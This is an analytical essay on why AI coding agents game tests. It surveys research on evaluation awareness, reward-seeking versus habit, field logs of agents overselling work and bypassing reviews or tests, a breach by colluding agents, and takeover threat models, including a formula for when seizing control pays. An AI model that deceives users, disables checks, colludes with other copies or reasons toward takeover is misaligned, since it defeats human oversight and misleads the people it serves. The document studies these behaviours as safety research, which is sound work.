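The checker may itself be an AI model with preferences about the outcome. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. When the prompt explained that training would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly chose "compliant" in 86% of its answers. When the researchers reversed the consequence,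 the rate fell to 17%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the rate to 7%, but the judge then gave no usable label about three quarters of the time, mostly because it refused.

Neither account of test gaming explains this well. The judge's answer depended on the consequence, so it wasn't a simple reflex, and nothing in the prompt rewarded the wrong label. The judge seems to have cared about how a later model would behave. Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and judges from other companies mislabelled far less often. Even so, a developer who replaces human reviewers with AI judges can't assume that the chance of detection depends only on the judges' skill.

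### How agents behave when they suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested has reason to expect that somebody will look at what it does. Comparing its behaviour with and without that suspicion therefore gives a rough estimate of the effect of weaker oversight.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) used staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log or deliberately doing badly on a test. The released version of o3 sometimes remarked that a situation looked like an alignment test. According to OpenAI, which followed up this work in a March 2026 study of metagaming, such reasoning causally affected how often o3 misbehaved.

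The follow-up traced the suspicion to o3's capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks. Over that training, the share of alignment tests in which the model expressed the suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't become suspicious in general.

In the test where a high score would block the model's release, reasoning about being evaluated became more common during training. It didn't become more common when a low score would block release, although both prompts disclosed the evaluation. The reasoning seems to depend on the consequences of the score, which is more like calculation than a reflex triggered by recognizing a test.

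Some transcripts contain reasoning about detection. In one that OpenAI chose as an illustration, a late o3 checkpoint considered breaking a rule against using code, worked out that somebody could see its calls, and decided to obey. OpenAI warns that a model that obeys for this reason would behave well only when it believes it is being monitored. The model might conclude that nobody is logging its actions if, for example, a customer has strict rules on data retention.

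Lynch and colleagues studied agents with broad permissions in simulated workplaces, running each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the agent's superiors overrule its objection to an AI experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. The 11 other models together interfered covertly in one of 220 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one partly on Gemini, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the models.

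In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. If it had been behaving well to please a grader, suspecting a test should have made it more careful, though these samples are too small to rule out a large effect. The sabotage also fit Gemini's objection to the experiment and wasn't a way to earn a higher score.

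Researchers can also directly change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in an older scenario from 0% to about 7%. Some of its restraint evidently depended on recognising the test, but in most runs it behaved well without that recognition.

Suspicion made less difference in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, most with a planted clue that led to the answer. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Agents cheated no less in runs where they voiced suspicion that someone was testing their honesty. This is evidence against the simple view that suspecting a test deters cheating, but agents may have become suspicious mainly after finding the clue, when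 they were also most able to cheat.

When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's agent software with a general-purpose version, Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97% on the same kinds of task. Habits tied to context could explain this jump. The model could also have thought it was less likely to be caught, but there is no obvious reason why the general-purpose software would lead it to expect so much less oversight.

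Counting how often models voice suspicion of being tested is also an unreliable way to compare them. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 18 from its own capability evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 incidents, the agent exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. In five, the agent's actions might have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes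 that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

These counts can't be treated as rates, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own evaluations, which had turned up more than 100 cheating solutions, and companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. The list still suggests that the chance of detection depends heavily on who looks. Someone reading the logs could have caught every agent on the list, while a user relying on the agent's own account could have missed several. The concealment also suggests that some agents took detection into account, although a habit of writing reassuring reports could explain the milder cases.

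### Recognising a test without caring about its grade

A model can recognise a test without seeking a high score. Any capable model, nostalgebraist argues, will try to infer where its input came from, much as a reader infers what kind of book they have picked up. On this view, even a large rise in test awareness may reflect only a better understanding of the situation.

Recognising a test could also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the grade. The model might think that nobody real can get hurt, or the scene might resemble training examples in which it learned to behave well. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed less readily when it recognised the test, whereas it would presumably have blackmailed more readily if it had thought that its victim was imaginary. That leaves concern for the grade and learned good behaviour as explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish them. For Gemini,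 a belief that the experiment was fictional may have cancelled out any extra caution.

Schoen replied in the essay's comments that models reason about monitors and rewards that their tasks never mention, and cited the experiments that changed models' beliefs about what graders want. nostalgebraist answered that those experiments were interesting and did not dispute that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. They still disagree, mainly about how much of this carries over into ordinary use.

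The objection is sound against rates of test awareness, which don't measure a model's goals. It is much weaker against the late o3 checkpoint's honesty, which changed with the grader's supposed preference. To apply that method to oversight, researchers would need to separately vary whether a model believes it is being tested and what it believes the test rewards. A model that merely recognises tests should behave the same whatever the test rewards.

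Another reader of the essay pointed out that training runs are not only graded but also mostly long and unsupervised, while much everyday coding involves short turns and frequent guidance. An agent may therefore behave well in everyday use because a person keeps correcting it, not because there is no score. The same reader described leaving an agent to work until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later it reported success, having disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hardcoded answers for 10 more. If long unsupervised runs bring out this behaviour, good conduct in closely supervised sessions is a poor guide to how an agent will behave unsupervised.

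## What test gaming in real use reveals about the two accounts

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers built. Two studies from 2026 examined logs of developers' ordinary work with coding agents. They show roughly how often agents mislead developers or get around checks, but much less about why agents do it.

### How often agents mislead developers or evade checks

The research lab Transluce looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check without the user's permission, for example by deleting a failing test or bypassing a required review. Only some of this behaviour is test gaming, since an agent that skips a code review hasn't made its work pass any check.

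Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. While refining the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. As part of this process, the researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

| | Public sessions: severe | Public sessions: all cases | Transluce's own sessions: severe | Transluce's own sessions: all cases |
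|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

The roughly 5,000 public sessions come from SWE-chat, a dataset of logs that developers agreed to share. The headline rate of about 2% applies only to these sessions. Across all 8,600 sessions, the rate of severe cases for each behaviour is nearer 1%.

One user accounts for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's explicit rules on code review gave the agents more rules to break. Monitor evasion can't occur in a session with no tests or review rules, so the average rate understates how often agents evade checks when there are some. This may also explain part of the gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own, although the users and tasks differed too.

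*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. It counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted possible cases, then discarded nearly half after checking whether the quoted evidence supported them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those genuine.

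The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction (38% of cases), followed by misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and inaccurate self-reporting (23%). Some cases fell into more than one category. In about nine in ten cases, the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust. Where the log recorded how a problem was resolved, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases, and the developer had to push back in 91%.

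Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting and instruction violations made up a growing share of those failures. Both could still have become less common per message. For example, if failures fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share involving inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 4 to 2.5 per 100 messages.

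The rise in inaccurate self-reporting may also partly reflect a change in how people use agents. Inaccurate reports make up 27% of failures in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, and 20% in sessions inside a code editor. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, and the rise is not statistically significant within either type of session. Command-line sessions also have fewer failures per message, so their growing share could account for some of the overall decline in failures.

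Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards in training favour working code and apparent completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Both accounts of test gaming are consistent with this. If graders didn't score reports for accuracy, training would leave a habit of overclaiming in place, and a reward-seeker would have little reason to report accurately.

Counting complaints misses test gaming that users don't notice. Suppose an agent hardcodes the answers for "1h30m" and "2h05m" in the duration converter and the developer never tries another input. The developer won't object, so Tang and colleagues' method will record nothing. Transluce's judge could find the special case in the transcript, but it has trouble detecting lies of omission, such as calling code ready to merge when a required review never ran. It also can't always assess how much a skipped test mattered. Some users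 may have been happy for the agent to skip a check. For example, one agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main branch, and the user just asked for more changes.

The two studies aren't independent, because both include SWE-chat. Both also rely on logs that developers made public, and those developers may not use agents the way other people do.

### What the logs suggest about motive

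Some of the cases Transluce describes look like habits. The first time one agent tried to save its changes, it used a flag that skips the project's automatic checks. No check had failed, and the agent's reasoning didn't mention any.

Another agent had code ready to merge, but the project's main branch required a reviewer's approval. The agent switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on. This behavior is harder to describe as a fixed response to a cue, since each step makes sense only as part of a plan to get around the requirement. But the goal of finishing the job would explain that plan just as well as the goal of earning a score. In severe cases, agents often justified disabling checks as "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they thought the code change was small.

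A third agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to rely on. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent treated each one as a specific choice, wrote the invented choices into a file and presented them as the user's decisions. This resembles the legal memo with an empty slot for a third case. A habit of filling required gaps would explain the behavior, and so would a belief that a grader would check only whether the file was complete.

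Persistence after complaints is somewhat better evidence for habit. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after users repeatedly asked them to stop. An agent seeking the user's approval should have stopped, but one that expected a different grader to reward caution might have continued. The logs record what the agents did and some of their reasoning, but no one experimentally varied what the agents believed about a grader.

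### Cheating in tests and good conduct at work

nostalgebraist's essay on graded episodes tries to explain a contrast between how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in tests and how it behaves in his own work. METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

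Yet nostalgebraist uses Sol almost every day and isn't sure he has ever seen it cheat. He argues that a model that treated every request as Sol treated METR's tasks would be nearly useless. Much of his work with Sol is discussing software design, but he also gives it ordinary coding tasks, and he says it doesn't alter tests to make them pass. If anything, he has to push it to delete tests that are no longer useful. He has milder complaints, such as that it doesn't mention flaws in its work that it probably knows about.

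nostalgebraist's explanation is that models respond to whether a task looks graded, meaning that its form suggests a score at the end, even if none exists. He thinks they flexibly pursue reward on such tasks and elsewhere show only reflexes left over from training. METR's tasks fit the description well because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

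He distinguishes this from a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Designers of honesty tests try to make them look like real use, and can change them once models learn to spot them. Developers don't have the same reason to disguise training tasks and benchmarks, so their form should stay recognisable. A user can also reproduce that form by accident, for instance by putting an agent in an automated loop that keeps reporting a score.

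He has tried something like this himself. When he gave models a number to raise, they fixated on it and found solutions that raised the number without serving its purpose. He then gave them the scoring criteria without any scores, as a guide to what he wanted, and asked them to use their judgement. The results were much closer to what he had in mind. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and in the second version he also told the models not to apply the criteria literally, which alone could have changed their behaviour.

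His daily experience is compatible with the field data. If each session had an independent 2% risk of a severe case, someone would have a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 sessions. At 0.1%, the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, that chance would be 90%. Neither figure measures Sol's behavior, since Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model was recorded.

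### The Hugging Face incident

The other case in nostalgebraist's contrast is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

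*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts. Around 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the message board had concluded that it couldn't solve its own task legitimately.

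Within hours, the agents had a general way to obtain the answers. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept those answers, because they wrongly believed it would fail an agent that had clearly cheated. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

The ExploitGym agents' behavior is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than the earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. In those incidents, finding the hidden information and earning the score required the same actions. Many of the ExploitGym agents kept working on the scorer after they could already get the answers. An agent seeking only the answers would have stopped, and no simple habit would lead to days of research into how a scorer treats suspicious submissions.

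However, the incident doesn't fit the idea that each agent wanted only reward on its own episode. Some agents deliberately ended their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it thought it had little left to lose, and some may have thought so. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the agents may have learned some of their cooperation there before July.

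The incident is also weaker evidence about Sol than the contrast suggests. An unreleased internal model was mainly responsible, and Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. So comparing the agents at Hugging Face with the assistant in nostalgebraist's editor partly compares different models. METR tested Sol itself, so its result doesn't have this problem.

### Schoen's objections

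Bronson Schoen raised several further objections in the comments on the essay. First, he thinks nostalgebraist gives too much weight to his own experience. Schoen believes most people who use these models for coding see them game rewards fairly regularly, and he cites Greenblatt's report of frequent cheating on very hard projects.

Sol's record outside METR's tasks gives this some support. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of OpenAI's own reports of misbehaviour by Sol came from "deployment simulation", which runs a model on situations taken from real use. Those situations shouldn't look any more like graded tests than real use. But going beyond what a user asked for is a broader failing than cheating,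 and a model could do it often without ever hardcoding test answers.

Schoen also disputes that good software design shows that skill carries over from graded tasks to ungraded ones. Developers commonly have one model grade another's work against model-written criteria, so Sol's developers may well have trained it on design directly. If so, Sol might not distinguish a design discussion from a graded task.

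nostalgebraist replied that frequent gaming in other people's coding work is plausible and consistent with his argument, since he expects behaviour to depend on context. Schoen answered that this is a much weaker claim than the one the essay seems to make. I think he has a point. "Models behave differently in different contexts" is compatible with almost any field data. The more interesting claim is that a task's graded appearance changes behaviour when its difficulty, length and supervision stay the same, and nobody has tested that properly.

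### Other explanations for the contrast

METR's tasks and nostalgebraist's design discussions differ in many ways besides whether they look graded. One reader suggested that run length and supervision explain the difference in behavior, which also fits the ExploitGym agents. The field data are less clear. Developers objected to about 5 failures per 100 user messages in command-line sessions and 13 per 100 in editor sessions, although command-line work is usually less closely supervised. But these rates are hard to compare, because one command-line message can set off far more work and a developer who isn't watching has fewer chances to object.

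Task difficulty is another possible explanation. One commenter suggested that models may cheat only as a last resort. METR's tasks take people up to a day, and the agent that started the message board believed its task was impossible. The reward-seeker in the toy model fixes easy bugs honestly, so good behaviour on easy work is weak evidence that a model isn't seeking reward.

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests why agents might behave worse as they get stuck. If a training environment has no simulated user, an agent never earns reward for admitting that it can't do the task. Even if developers add impossible tasks that reward this admission, those tasks may all be short, so the agent could learn to report failure early but never after hours of work. The author has no direct evidence about how developers simulate users and calls these guesses speculative. The guesses would explain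 why users report such different rates of cheating, since each user's work may resemble a different set of training environments.

The same essay describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write special cases for faulty tests, then removed every solution that did so from the resulting data. A model trained on the remaining solutions still gamed tests far more often than before. The reasoning behind the honest solutions had apparently passed on the tendency. So it wouldn't be surprising if an agent sometimes gamed tests in real use even after its developer had closed every loophole in training, and it could do so without thinking about a grader.

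Another commenter speculated that developers might finish training with a stage based on human preferences, in which people who know the field compare the model's attempts at hard, realistic tasks and choose the ones they like. This would favour skilled work and good conduct together in situations like those the raters saw, but could leave the ruthless behaviour in place elsewhere. The commenter later partly retracted the suggestion because they had meant to describe training on AI feedback.

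Good conduct might also come from reinforcement learning with richer graders. An agent can easily guess what a test script checks, but if a grader applies a dozen criteria to a prompt that looks like real use, the agent may find that doing what the user wants is the easiest way to score well. A conditioning reward-seeker that imagines such a grader could be an excellent partner in a design discussion. nostalgebraist's experience is therefore evidence against the view that agents always imagine a crude grader, but only weak evidence against conditioning in general.

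These explanations can all be true at once, but an experimenter could change one condition at a time. For the duration converter, that might mean:

| Explanation | Change that should increase hardcoding |
|---|---|
| Graded-looking tasks | Present the same bug as a benchmark item with a score |
| Run length and supervision | Leave the agent to work alone for hours |
| Difficulty | Make the bug too hard for the agent to fix |
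| Preference training | Choose a kind of project that raters never saw |
| Richer graders | Make the apparent scoring rule simple and easy to guess |

Even a large effect of graded appearance wouldn't settle the choice between the accounts, because a habit might respond to the benchmark format itself.

### Whether newer models still cheat

Sol was already a few months old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR's page of time horizons doesn't settle whether newer models cheat as much on its tasks. As of August 2026, the latest model on the page was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. But cheating remains common in some recent models on other tests, such as Phan and colleagues' benchmark.

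OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0.0% for Astra.

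A fall to zero could mean that OpenAI removed the tendency, or that Astra learned what graders want in situations like this one. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

METR had anticipated this problem in its report on Sol. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Good results are therefore hard to interpret, though not necessarily a bad sign.

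### How far gaming in real use should change a forecast

The bare fact that an agent games tests in real use can settle little about why it does so, as a small Bayesian calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster considers three explanations for the gaming, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for learned heuristics, 0.2 for a conditioning reward-seeker and 0.3 for a non-conditioning reward-seeker. The non-conditioning reward-seeker loses its reason to game when it believes that nobody is scoring it.

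The forecaster then learns that the agent games tests in real use. Habits and conditioning both make this likely, so each gets a chance of 0.8, while the non-conditioning reward-seeker gets 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance and dividing by the total gives the updated probabilities:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of gaming in real use | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
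| Learned heuristics | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Conditioning reward-seeker | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Non-conditioning reward-seeker | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Test gaming in real use is evidence against the non-conditioning reward-seeker, but learned heuristics are still 2.5 times as likely as the conditioning reward-seeker, just as they were before the observation. A thousand more such examples wouldn't change that ratio, as long as both explanations predicted them equally well.

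nostalgebraist's argument weakens even the part of the update that did something. If many real tasks look graded, a non-conditioning reward-seeker will often think that somebody is scoring it and game them. Raising its chance of gaming from 0.2 to 0.5 gives updated probabilities of about 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21. The forecaster would then have learned rather little. Gaming in a session that plainly had no grader would be more informative, but a log seldom reveals whether the agent saw it that way.

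Changing the agent's beliefs about what the grader rewards would better distinguish the explanations. Suppose a developer convinces the agent that graders now run hundreds of random durations and reject hardcoded answers, but the agent goes on hardcoding exactly as before. We would expect this from a habit, so the probability of this result is 0.9 if the agent learned heuristics. Either kind of reward-seeker should have changed its behaviour, so the probability is 0.2 for each, which allows for the possibility that the agent didn't adopt the new belief. Applying these to the updated probabilities in the table gives about 0.89 for heuristics, 0.08 for conditioning and 0.03 for non-conditioning.

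The chance that the agent stops hardcoding instead is 0.1 under heuristics and 0.8 under both conditioning and non-conditioning. If it does stop, the probability of heuristics falls to 0.19, while conditioning rises to 0.59 and non-conditioning to 0.22. The belief experiments on OpenAI's late o3 checkpoint had this kind of result for honesty, although they didn't test hardcoding and the checkpoint was never released.

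Changing what the grader rewards can't separate the two kinds of reward-seeker, because both respond to the change. To separate them, the developer would have to restore the agent's original belief about what graders reward, then convince it that nobody will score the work. Suppose the chance that the agent then returns to hardcoding is 0.9 if it learned heuristics, 0.9 if it is a conditioning reward-seeker and 0.2 if it is a non-conditioning one. If it does return to hardcoding, the forecaster's probabilities for the three would become about 0.22, 0.72 and 0.06. Developers could run both checks on copies of real sessions, which would keep the work ordinary and change only what the agent believes.

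## Which account implies more dangerous future agents

An agent that hardcodes two answers into a duration converter does the same damage whether it acts from habit or to earn a score. How dangerous future agents are depends more on what the same motive would lead a far more capable agent to do, and on whether developers could notice and respond in time. A very capable reward-seeker could probably do more harm than a very capable agent that acts from habit, but developers would also have ways to detect and influence the reward-seeker that don't work on habits.

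### From hardcoding to taking control

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra makes the best-known argument that reward-seeking could end in disaster. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, then puts a huge number of copies to work and continues to reward them for results. Research soon moves too fast for people to judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of whatever determines its reward than by pleasing the people who assign it.

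Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method is enough to produce a powerful model, and that it takes only the obvious precautions. Given these assumptions, Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. Cotra is describing what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and doesn't assume that nobody will.

The case that reward-seekers are more dangerous than agents with learned habits has four premises:

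1. A reward-seeker adapts its methods to whatever will score well.
2. Greater capability gives it new methods.
3. At some level of capability, controlling the source of reward is the surest way to get it.
4. Habits tuned to training don't produce plans like this.

A pure reward-seeker adapts its methods by definition, but it is less clear how well real agents do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days working out how to fool a scorer, but models in Yudelson and Ivanov's maze usually didn't look for the file that would have let them game their reward. An agent that settles for the first exploit it thinks of is far from planning a takeover.

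Greater capability gives an agent new ways to game its reward. In the lab, Alex can raise its ratings by flattering people or exploiting their mistakes. After release, it could also alter records, threaten people or edit its reward directly. But a more capable agent also succeeds more often at honest work, and in the toy model a reward-seeker has no reason to game a task that it can nearly always do honestly. Cotra replies that reward will always fall short of the maximum while people control it, because people make mistakes and Magma has to reserve higher rewards for better results so that training can improve the model. This seems right for an agent still in training, although the shortfall could be small.

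A reward-seeker also needs an opportunity to use a new method. Carlsmith points out that developers can avoid giving it the chance to seize control of its reward, for example by keeping the scoring system on machines it can't reach. This works only as long as the developers' security keeps up with the agent's abilities, and in Cotra's story the company lets its security fall behind.

### Why an agent would take over for a score

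The premise about controlling the source of reward is the hardest to accept, because conquering the world seems far too much trouble for a high score on one task. Alex Mallen shares some of this scepticism but argues that even an agent with a modest goal may want to make sure of achieving it, an idea Redwood Research calls "outcome enforcement". People are unpredictable and may be living through an upheaval in the balance of power, so a sufficiently capable agent could find it more reliable to take what it wants by force than to depend on them.

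Cotra notes that Alex might understand "reward" in several ways, most of which would eventually give it a reason to take control. If Alex cares about a number in a database, it could seize and defend the datacentre. If it cares about people entering a high rating, it could coerce them. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it could control everything they see. In each case Alex is skilfully applying what it learned to a new situation, which can happen even if training hasn't gone wrong in the usual sense. Cotra therefore expects this risk to grow as models get better at generalising.

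The argument is easier to assess with a small calculation. Let 1 be the best outcome for the agent, v the value it expects from cooperating, f the value it expects after a failed takeover and p the chance that a takeover succeeds. The agent does better by trying when

p > (v − f)/(1 − f)

With invented numbers, and assuming that failure leaves the agent with nothing (f = 0):

| Agent | Value of cooperating | Takeover pays if its chance of success exceeds |
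|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker that earns 80% of the maximum from ordinary work | 0.80 | 80% |
| Reward-seeker whose developer guarantees it 99% | 0.99 | 99% |
| Reward-seeker promised 99%, with a 10% risk that it gets nothing | 0.89 | 89% |
| Schemer that expects 1% of what it wants while people stay in control | 0.01 | 1% |

A schemer has reason to gamble at very poor odds, while a reward-seeker should wait until it is nearly sure of winning. But the confidence a reward-seeker needs is always below 100%, and an agent far more capable than people might well reach it. Promises become less useful if the agent doubts that people will be able to keep them.

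The formula also gives a reason to expect early, clumsy attempts from agents that care only about the current episode. Such an agent loses little if somebody discovers its misconduct the following week, so f is close to v and the threshold falls towards zero. The agent then has reason to make an attempt even when success is very unlikely. Redwood Research expects this recklessness from reward-seekers that developers haven't yet trained against such attempts, which is one reason it thinks people will notice them.

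A takeover also has to be feasible within what the agent regards as its episode, unless many copies work together. Copies that each want reward for themselves have trouble cooperating. Redwood Research discusses this problem for agents that value only one action at a time, and compares it to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in decision theory. A stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift but will have no selfish reason to pay once in town, so a driver who foresees this won't stop. Similarly, an agent that has just seized the reward system has no selfish reason to reward the copies that helped it. Each helper might also prefer to let others risk detection.

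Neither obstacle is very reassuring. Repaying the helpers would take almost no resources, so a little regard for other copies, or just a tendency to honour bargains that are easy to fulfil, could be enough to keep them cooperating.

Cotra's story also depends on people continuing to reward Alex after release. If the weights stay fixed and nobody computes a reward, Alex has no source of reward to capture, though a conditioning reward-seeker might act as if it did. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that keep training on their work after release, as Cursor's coding agent does.

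### Habits that could favour power

Redwood Research suspects that rote habits such as hardcoding are less dangerous than reward-seeking, because they involve less ambition and produce coherent behaviour only in familiar circumstances. For example, a habit of adding special cases for failing tests gives an agent no reason to acquire a datacentre, though other habits it has learned might.

Cotra expects Alex to seek control even if it doesn't care about reward. Alex might instead acquire a jumble of strange desires, much as humans did under evolution, and it could probably satisfy those desires better if people couldn't retrain it. Cotra doesn't expect moral scruples to prevent this, because Alex would need an extreme respect for rules to leave people fully in charge.

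This argument applies only to some habits. A lasting desire to explore or accumulate things might give an agent a reason to want freedom from people, but an urge to turn red test lines green does not. Cotra infers rather quickly that an agent with many motives would make plans for its own future. An agent made up of habits triggered by cues might never make such plans, however capable it was at each task.

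*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains how ordinary training might produce a desire for power. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and concerns Agent-3, an imagined model that can do the work of a research engineer. Knowledge and resources help with almost any task, so training might reinforce acquiring them until the agent values them for their own sake. For example, a coding agent might learn to request the broadest permissions available at the start of every job because they so often helped. If a million copies with this habit ran a company's computers, they could gain a good deal of control without any plan to take over.

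Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to be prominent in such a model. Their estimates were 50%, 5% and 20% for reward or reinforcement, and 50%, 80% and 50% for goals that merely correlated with reward in training, including a drive for power or resources. An agent can have several goals, so the figures can add up to more than 100%. Their estimates that the agent would pursue different goals in different contexts were much closer together, at 80%, 90% and 80%. In their scenario, a later model called Agent-4 has goals that correlated with reward in training, and pretends to follow the company's rules.

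These are guesses from April 2025, before the experiments that changed models' beliefs about graders. Close collaborators differed tenfold, which shows how weakly the theoretical arguments constrained the answer. Still, the forecast is a useful corrective to the idea that an agent is safe if it doesn't care about reward, because the scenario's most dangerous model isn't a reward-seeker.

Habits also have the drawback that their failures don't respond to incentives. A developer can't stop a harmful habit by threatening review or offering a high score, and has to find the cue that triggers it and retrain the agent. Rare cues are easy to miss. If a harmful habit appears in one job in 100,000, a test of 10,000 jobs has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but a million real jobs would produce about ten cases.

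A habit operates whether or not people are watching, unless signs of oversight are part of its cue. Carlsmith argues that a model that isn't trying to do well on its evaluation will usually show a bad goal in tests, even if that lowers its reward. For instance, a model that looks at private files at work out of curiosity will also do so during a test. Developers still have to think of the right test, but the model won't be trying to pass it.

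### Cheap to satisfy and willing to inform

Many reward-seekers would want something that developers could very easily provide. Mallen suggests "satiating" them by giving them most of the reward they want as long as they appear to cooperate. For example, a coding agent might receive a high score at the start of a job, regardless of the test results. If its remaining motives were helpful, it could then concentrate on fixing the code. The idea is still speculative, and a satiated agent might lose interest in working hard, or any ambitious motives it had might gain more influence over its behaviour.

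Developers could also redirect a reward-seeker by describing a new reward, but only if it believes them. Mallen therefore recommends keeping a section of the prompt in which developers never lie about rewards. They might be tempted to lie there after training, but agents that learn from experience during use would probably find out, and developers would then lose an important way to influence them.

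Reward-seeking copies of an agent don't share a common goal, which makes it easier to use one to monitor another. If the monitor sees the other copy sabotage the scheduling system, it can earn reward by reporting the sabotage and gains nothing by hiding it. This fails once agents can produce attacks too subtle for people to recognise even after a report, because the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward for reporting them. It can also fail if the monitor expects the other copy to succeed and reward it for staying silent.

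If nobody could take over for at least six months, a reward-seeker whose episode lasts a week would have no reason to help prepare a takeover, and would expose another agent's preparations if doing so were rewarded. A schemer would have reason to start preparing now. This is part of why Carlsmith considers schemers the most dangerous kind of misaligned model.

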